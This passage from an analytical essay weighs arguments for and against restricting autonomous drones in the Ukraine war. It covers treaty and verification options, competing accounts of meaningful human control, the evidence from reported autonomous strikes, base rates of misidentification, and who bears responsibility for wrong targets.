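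Members of the treaty against anti-personnel mines, by contrast, promise never to use these mines "under any circumstances", whatever their enemy does. Ukraine joined but Russia did not, and in 2025 Ukraine moved to leave. This is probably the best evidence for Azhnyuk's view that a country under attack will not accept limits that its enemy ignores.

It also creates a problem for the campaigners. After November, Løvold concluded that states serious about binding rules would have to pursue them outside the CCW. That would get around Russia's veto, but a separate treaty modelled on the mine ban would bind Ukraine and not Russia, which is the danger raised in the arms-race argument. Its drafters could avoid this by copying the CCW's reciprocal rule, but the treaty would then not apply in the war where armies are developing these weapons fastest.

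### Would Russia cheat, and could anyone tell?

Russia's record gives Ukrainians little reason to trust it to keep a treaty. It broke the Budapest Memorandum. The United States, and later Dutch and German intelligence, concluded that Russian troops had used the choking agent chloropicrin in Ukraine. Russia denies this. It belongs to the Chemical Weapons Convention, which has an unusually thorough inspection system. Yet Ukraine has not left the convention or started making nerve gas. A country can tolerate some cheating if the cheater gains little by it. Azhnyuk thinks autonomy brings an enormous gain, and if he is right, tolerating violations would be much more dangerous.

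Checking compliance would also be harder than it is for missiles, which inspectors can count. A drone whose pilot chooses the target may look identical to one that chooses its own. Both need a camera and a processor, and an overnight update of the kind Azhnyuk described could turn one into the other after an inspector left.

One alternative is to check attacks instead of drones. In 2013 the physicists Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann proposed that armies keep a record of each attack, showing what the operator saw and ordered. The army would give a treaty body a short digital fingerprint of the record. The fingerprint would reveal no secrets, but it would no longer match if anyone later altered the record. Inspectors could then ask to see the records of selected attacks.

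This suits terminal guidance fairly well. The pilot locks on while the drone is still sending video, so the ground station can save a recording of that moment even if the link then fails and the drone blows itself up. A drone that found its own target beyond radio range would leave no such recording. But a fingerprint shows only that a file hasn't changed since it was lodged, and an army could lodge a staged recording. A country at war would also be reluctant to show its enemy's allies how it attacks.

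Investigators can also examine wreckage. In 2025 Ukraine's military intelligence took apart a Russian drone called the V2U and reported that it could search for and select targets by itself. Both armies collect many crashed drones, so either would have a fair chance of noticing if the other began using autonomous ones in large numbers. But a few secret attacks could easily go unnoticed, and an accused government could say that a pilot had been in control.

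So a treaty could probably expose widespread cheating once it began, but could do little to prevent it. Whether that is good enough depends on how quickly the victim could respond. Ukraine might need years if it had never written the software, but could send out an update of its own if it had the software ready and tested. An agreement that banned the use of these weapons while allowing research would therefore be much safer for Ukraine than one that banned development too.

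### Ukrainians disagree

Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, talks about autonomous weapons differently from Azhnyuk. He told the UN General Assembly in September 2025 that the world was in the most destructive arms race in history because it now included AI. He asked for global rules on AI in weapons and called them as urgent as preventing the spread of nuclear weapons. In the same speech he offered to export Ukrainian arms, so he evidently saw no contradiction between selling drones and wanting rules for them.

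Fedorov, the defence minister, also makes the nuclear comparison, but as a reason to get autonomous weapons. The two views are compatible if Ukraine would be among the countries that have the weapons and the rules would stop others from getting them. The nuclear powers made a similar bargain with other countries in 1968. It would be a poor model for drones, though, because governments can't restrict software and cheap airframes the way they restrict enriched uranium.

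Brovdi, the drone commander who fears a loss of control over military AI, is the hardest of the three to dismiss as naive about Russia, because his forces depend on drones every day. His warning does not amount to support for a treaty, and he still uses AI. But his view, like Zelenskyy's, makes it hard to argue that only people far from the front are free to worry about these weapons.

### Between a ban and a race

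Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who led the group that drafted the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, doubts that a sweeping ban would work. In *Army of None* (2018), he looked at past attempts to ban weapons and found that success depended on how horrible a weapon seemed, how useful it was, and how many countries had to cooperate. Autonomous drones are bad candidates for a ban on the last two counts, because they are useful and many countries can make them.

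Scharre discussed narrower options, including a ban only on autonomous weapons that target people, and informal "rules of the road" to stop machines from starting or widening a conflict by accident. The first resembles one of the ICRC's two bans. The military case for it is that armies need a machine's speed mainly against other machines, such as incoming missiles. The humane case is that a soldier can get away from a truck that is being targeted, but has no similar way to escape a weapon that targets people.

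The narrower ban would still be a serious loss for Ukraine. Russia attacks with large numbers of infantry, and Azhnyuk attributes most front-line casualties to FPV drones. Ukraine would keep its interceptors and its piloted drones, but it would give up the weapon that might best make up for its shortage of soldiers.

Countries would give up less under a no-first-use rule, which philosophers have proposed. They could develop and stockpile autonomous weapons, but could use them only after an enemy had used them. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 worked much like this for poison gas, because many countries joined on the condition that they could reply in kind. In the Second World War, Germany, Britain and the United States all held large stocks of gas but did not use it against one another on the battlefield.

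This rule avoids most of the arms-race argument. Ukraine would not have to trust Russia or slow its engineers down, and if Russia cheated, Ukraine could respond at once. The rule would satisfy campaigners less, because countries would still build the weapons, which could then spread. People who think it wrong for software to choose whom to kill would still object, even if the enemy did it first.

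The rule may also have come too late for this war. After the reported attacks near Bakhmut and in Zaporizhzhia, each government could say that the other had already met the condition for a reply. To start again, the two governments would have to agree on a date after which the next attack would count as the first, and on what would prove that no pilot had chosen the target.

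## Whether a launch decision is human control, and whether AI spares civilians

Azhnyuk says that launching a fully autonomous drone is itself a human decision, and he expects AI to make weapons less dangerous to civilians. Both claims would weaken the case for restrictions even if every country agreed to obey them.

### The artillery comparison

Azhnyuk told Latent Space that soldiers who fire artillery don't stop the shell 500 metres from its target and ask whether they still want to strike. "A human decision is always made at some point," he said, and with a fully autonomous drone that point is the launch.

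He is right that control need not last until impact. People who fire a shell are responsible for it even though they can't call it back. But a gunner chooses where the shell will land, within some margin of error. Under the Red Cross's 2021 definition, which Wood quotes in *Autonomous Weapons Systems and Force Short of War* (2022), the user of an autonomous weapon "does not choose, or even know, the specific target(s)".

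The philosopher Johannes Himmelreich has proposed a test that makes the difference more exact. As Amoroso and Tamburrini (2021) report in *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems*, a commander controls an outcome if some order would bring it about in all relevantly similar situations and it would not happen without that order. A commander who orders guns to shell a crossroads controls whether the crossroads gets hit. A commander who sends a drone to hunt trucks along a road controls whether it attacks something that the software classifies as a truck, but not which vehicle, because a launch two minutes later might have led the drone to a different one.

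The comparison with artillery gets weaker the longer and farther a drone searches. Suppose a shell endangers everyone within 50 metres of where it lands and arrives 40 seconds after firing. A drone that may search one square kilometre for 20 minutes could strike anywhere in an area about 130 times as large, over a period 30 times as long. Unlike the shell, which harms whoever is there, the drone can pass over things that don't match its target. But its user has to predict who might enter that square kilometre in the next 20 minutes and which of them the software might mistake for a target, while the gunner has to predict only who will be near the impact point for the next 40 seconds.

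### When a launch decision is enough

Wood (2026) gives a much fuller defence of launch decisions in *Ethics and Information Technology*. Wood argues that demanding human control over every individual attack amounts to a ban on autonomous weapons, and would also rule out automatic missile defences, which few people oppose. People control many machines, such as thermostats, without watching them. Commanders can likewise control a weapon in advance by setting where and when it operates, which sensors it uses and what it may attack, provided they understand its weaknesses.

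Wood's main example is an anti-tank weapon that recognises its targets by radar, sound and vibrations in the ground. It can tell a tank from a car but not from a bulldozer. A responsible commander would keep it away from building sites, and might use it near farms only at night, when farmers are unlikely to be using their machines. If it hit a bulldozer anyway, the commander would have taken a known risk and would be responsible for the result, like a soldier who throws a grenade into a building.

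This is a good argument for weapons that target tanks, which are big, loud and made of metal. It is harder to apply to infantry, because no radar signature distinguishes a soldier from a farmer. Wood also assumes that armies act in good faith, and thinks that nobody should use weapons that keep learning after launch.

The requirement that users understand the weapon is awkward for Azhnyuk, because his estimate of the value of full autonomy depends heavily on letting untrained soldiers launch drones from a phone. By Wood's standard, such a soldier controls the drone only if he knows what it tends to get wrong. An army could have trained officers set the limits beforehand and let the soldier only press the button, but then the officers would control the drone.

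Wood also says that someone who fires a gun blindly into the air has control of it but is using it with gross negligence. So even if a launch decision is control in this sense, the launch may still be unacceptable.

Amoroso and Tamburrini ask for more. They think a person must be able to catch the weapon's mistakes, answer for what it does, and make the moral decision to take a life. Limits set at launch achieve this only if they confine the weapon to such a small area and short time that a person has effectively chosen the target. A salvo of missiles fired at one particular line of tanks meets this standard, even if the missiles coordinate which tank each will hit. Britain's Brimstone missile can also search a "kill box", an area its user has marked, and attack what it finds there. Amoroso and Tamburrini call this a borderline case and would not allow it. The Royal Air Force once had Brimstones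 that worked only this way, and had to have them modified for Afghanistan because the rules of engagement there required a person to pick the target.

For attacks on people or crewed vehicles, Amoroso and Tamburrini would require a person to approve each target, even in a desert with no civilians. Somebody has to check whether a soldier is wounded or surrendering, since the law protects soldiers who are out of the fight. In Ukraine in May 2023, a Russian soldier in a trench near Bakhmut signaled to a Ukrainian drone that he wanted to surrender, and its pilots let him follow it to Ukrainian lines. A drone that nobody was watching would have needed software that could recognize the gesture.

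A drone attack could still be acceptable under both accounts if a commander sends the drone to destroy vehicles that a reconnaissance drone has just seen in one field, and gives it only a few minutes to do so. Azhnyuk says that drones watch almost every spot on the battlefield, so Ukraine could often work this way. But he means a good deal more than this by full autonomy.

A person's approval can also be a formality. Discussing American operations in Iran, Azhnyuk described software that goes through all the available data, lists 1,027 targets and prompts the user to press OK. He imagined the user looking at the list and thinking, "Yeah, sounds right." Wood argues that people who defer to a machine like this have handed it their judgement, even though they formally approve every strike. An officer who spends an hour working out where one autonomous drone may safely fly could have more control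 than one who approves a thousand targets in the same time.

### Mortars, cars and fog

Azhnyuk made the prediction about civilians in reply to a host who had worked on machine learning. The host asked what would happen if fog rolled in and the drones attacked the wrong thing. Vision software learns from example images and can fail badly in conditions those images don't cover, sometimes while reporting high confidence. Azhnyuk asked in return how anyone makes sure that mortar fire hits the right thing. He said a mortar can miss by half a kilometre, so the crew may have to fire again, whereas drones are much more precise. He thought that within five to ten years it would be "immoral to use weapons without AI", because such weapons would be more likely to cause unintended harm. He expects people to think the same about driving their own cars on public roads.

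Azhnyuk's reply about mortars doesn't answer the host's objection. Mortars are inaccurate, but the host was asking about mistaken identity, which precision doesn't prevent. A drone that mistakes an ambulance for an army truck will hit the ambulance precisely. Azhnyuk could still be right about the total harm, since a mortar crew that fires several inaccurate shells at one truck may kill more bystanders than a drone that occasionally picks the wrong vehicle.

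But another alternative to the mortar's role in this comparison is a piloted drone with terminal guidance, which is also precise and attacks only after a person has looked at the target. That drone uses AI too, so Azhnyuk's prediction could come true without giving anyone a reason to let software choose targets. The mortar is the fairer comparison where jamming is so heavy that pilots can't reach the target.

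Amoroso and Tamburrini point out that software could make fewer mistakes than people on average and still do worse in some situations. Researchers have tricked image-recognition programs into taking a school bus for an ostrich and a turtle for a rifle. Those programs are old now, but people and machines still make different mistakes, so a person who checks the software's choice can catch some of its mistakes. Software can also repeat an error on a larger scale than a tired pilot who misjudges one vehicle, because every drone with the same software may misjudge that kind of vehicle in the same light.

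Self-driving cars are the better comparison in one way, because their safety can be measured against that of human drivers. Companies that run self-driving taxis can count crashes per kilometre and compare that rate with the rate for human drivers on the same streets. There is no such count for a battlefield. The enemy will also try to fool the software with camouflage and decoys, which other drivers have no reason to do.

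Azhnyuk later conceded part of the objection. He told Latent Space that more complex behaviour brings more unusual situations for designers to handle and "more ways to do it wrong". He also said that some 200 Ukrainian companies were working on terminal guidance and that his seemed to be the only one that had solved it. The defence ministry's trials in September showed that other firms have since done well. Still, choosing targets is harder than terminal guidance, because the software has to reject everything it should not attack, including things its designers never thought of.

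### What the known cases show

The attack near Bakhmut is the best-known use of drones that chose their own targets. Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone maker, disclosed it to the magazine New Scientist in June 2026, about two years after it happened. According to Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled 'Terminator' drones to kill Russian soldiers* (2026), Ukrainian forces sent ten quadcopters to the front line with no radio link and no video. "Everything it sees will be killed," Kokhanovskyy said. Piloted drones later inspected the area and found "a couple of soldiers, one truck". Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026) adds that Kokhanovskyy wants Ukraine to change its rules against such attacks.

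If this unconfirmed account is accurate, any bystander's safety depended on whether the people who launched the drones were right that only Russians were in the area, not on the software. The attack was therefore a lot like shelling, and Azhnyuk's comparison fits it better than it fits a drone that is supposed to tell people apart.

Ten drones are also too few to measure an error rate. Even if all ten had attacked lawful targets, the true error rate could still be as high as 26%, at the usual 95% confidence level. To show with the same confidence that the rate was below 1%, an army would need about 300 attacks in a row under similar conditions without a mistake.

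The Russian drone that hit Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026 killed a 19-year-old student and two men in their forties. Local officials concluded it was fully autonomous after they found an Nvidia minicomputer in the debris, according to Yildirim, and experts said AI had made the final decision to strike. Robert Sparrow, a philosopher at Monash University who supports a ban on autonomous weapons, expresses doubts in an interview for Jacobin's *The Killer AI Robots Are Already Here* (2026). He points out that people had chosen both the petrol station and the kind of object to hit, so the software had little left to choose. He compares the drone to the Harpy, an older Israeli weapon that flies around until somebody switches on an air-defence radar, then crashes into it.

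Whoever is right about that, the attack is poor evidence about mistaken identity, because the drone crashed before it reached its target. The people who sent it had aimed it at fuel in a city, so it might have killed more civilians if it had worked perfectly.

Kateryna Bondar, a CSIS researcher who used to advise the Ukrainian government, told GZERO Media in 2025 that recognition software had classed a Ukrainian soldier as a Russian one. Nobody died, but the people who saw the mistake decided that they could not leave such decisions to a machine. Bondar said that false positives, in which the software reports a target that isn't one, were "still way too high". She gave no rate, and developers have had well over a year since then to improve the software.

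None of these cases can show whether AI spares civilians. To find out, researchers would need to know how many attacks each kind of weapon made, how many hit the wrong person or object, and how many civilians were nearby. They would have to compare autonomous drones with piloted ones and with mortars, against similar targets in similar places and weather. Somebody independent of the armies and manufacturers would then have to check the results. No such comparison appears to be public. The success rates that Azhnyuk relayed from the soldier called Grom don't count attacks on the wrong target separately.

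The data would also be hard to collect. Small Wars Journal warns that drones without a data link may leave no operator logs or video. Azhnyuk's autonomous bomber would partly solve this by flying home with its recording.

### A front line and a town

Azhnyuk said that the front in Ukraine has "dead zones" with virtually no civilians, because everyone has left. He said that the decision carries "a different level of responsibility" in a counterterrorist operation, where civilians may be present.

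A worked example with invented figures shows how much this matters. Suppose a system flags 95% of combatants as targets and wrongly flags 5% of civilians. An army uses it on 10,000 people in a front-line zone, where 99% are combatants, and on 10,000 people in a town, where 1% are.

| | Front-line zone | Town |
|---|---|---|
| Combatants present | 9,900 | 100 |
| Civilians present | 100 | 9,900 |
| Combatants flagged | 9,405 | 95 |
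| Civilians flagged | 5 | 495 |
| Share of flagged people who are combatants | Over 99.9% | About 16% |

The software is equally accurate in both places, yet in the town about five of every six people it flags are civilians. For 99% of the people it flags there to be combatants, it would have to wrongly flag only about one civilian in 10,000, instead of one in 20. So even an excellent record at the front would not show that the same drone was fit to sell to a counterterrorist force.

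The front is also more complicated than the table. Ukrainian soldiers are there too, as Bondar's case shows, and a drone must not attack them either. Some of the Russian combatants will be wounded or trying to surrender. The empty zone is also narrow compared with the range of the drones. Azhnyuk told Latent Space that many hits now happen 30 to 40 kilometres away, but many civilians live closer to the fighting than that. Kherson, a city on the front line, still had tens of thousands of residents in 2025. Most of the civilians a Ukrainian drone might hit in occupied territory are Ukrainians.

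### Who answers for a wrong target

Campaigners for a treaty warn that if a drone kills one of the civilians in the town, a court might find nobody guilty. Amoroso and Tamburrini expect the commander to say the software made a bizarre error nobody could have foreseen. They expect the people who built and approved the weapon to say they could not have tested it for every battlefield.

The philosopher Susanne Burri, whom they cite, replies that commanders should launch such a weapon only where they can tell that its attacks will be permissible, and are to blame if they launch it anywhere else. Wood takes a similar view. This view deals well with a reckless commander who sends an anti-tank weapon over a building site, but less well with a careful one who followed a manual that was wrong.

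The state could pay compensation without anyone having to prove fault. Amoroso and Tamburrini object that compensation can't replace punishment, because only a criminal conviction condemns the person who did wrong. But courts today don't convict someone every time soldiers kill a civilian by mistake, and a gunner who honestly misreads a map is not a war criminal. With a fully autonomous drone, though, the fatal mistake may be the manufacturer's rather than the soldier's.

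Azhnyuk's remark that his staff are "just passing the ammunition" is fair for terminal guidance, because the pilot picks the target, but not for software that picks targets itself. A shell factory has no say in what gunners fire at, but a company that writes recognition software chooses the images used to train it and which faults to fix before release. The company may also set the confidence threshold above which the program attacks. In the example above, a lower threshold would identify more than 95% of combatants but would also flag more than 5% of civilians, so whoever sets it decides how many more civilians to endanger to hit more combatants.

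Wood would let the military set that threshold and list the markings that the drone must never attack. That would return some of the responsibility to commanders, but they could choose sensibly only if the company had measured the error rates and disclosed them. If the company hid those rates or never measured them, it would share the blame for the deaths even if no court could convict its staff.

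The ammunition comparison also fails because a shell doesn't change after delivery, while an overnight software update could change what a drone classifies as a truck. A commander who knew the old version's weaknesses might know none of the new version's.
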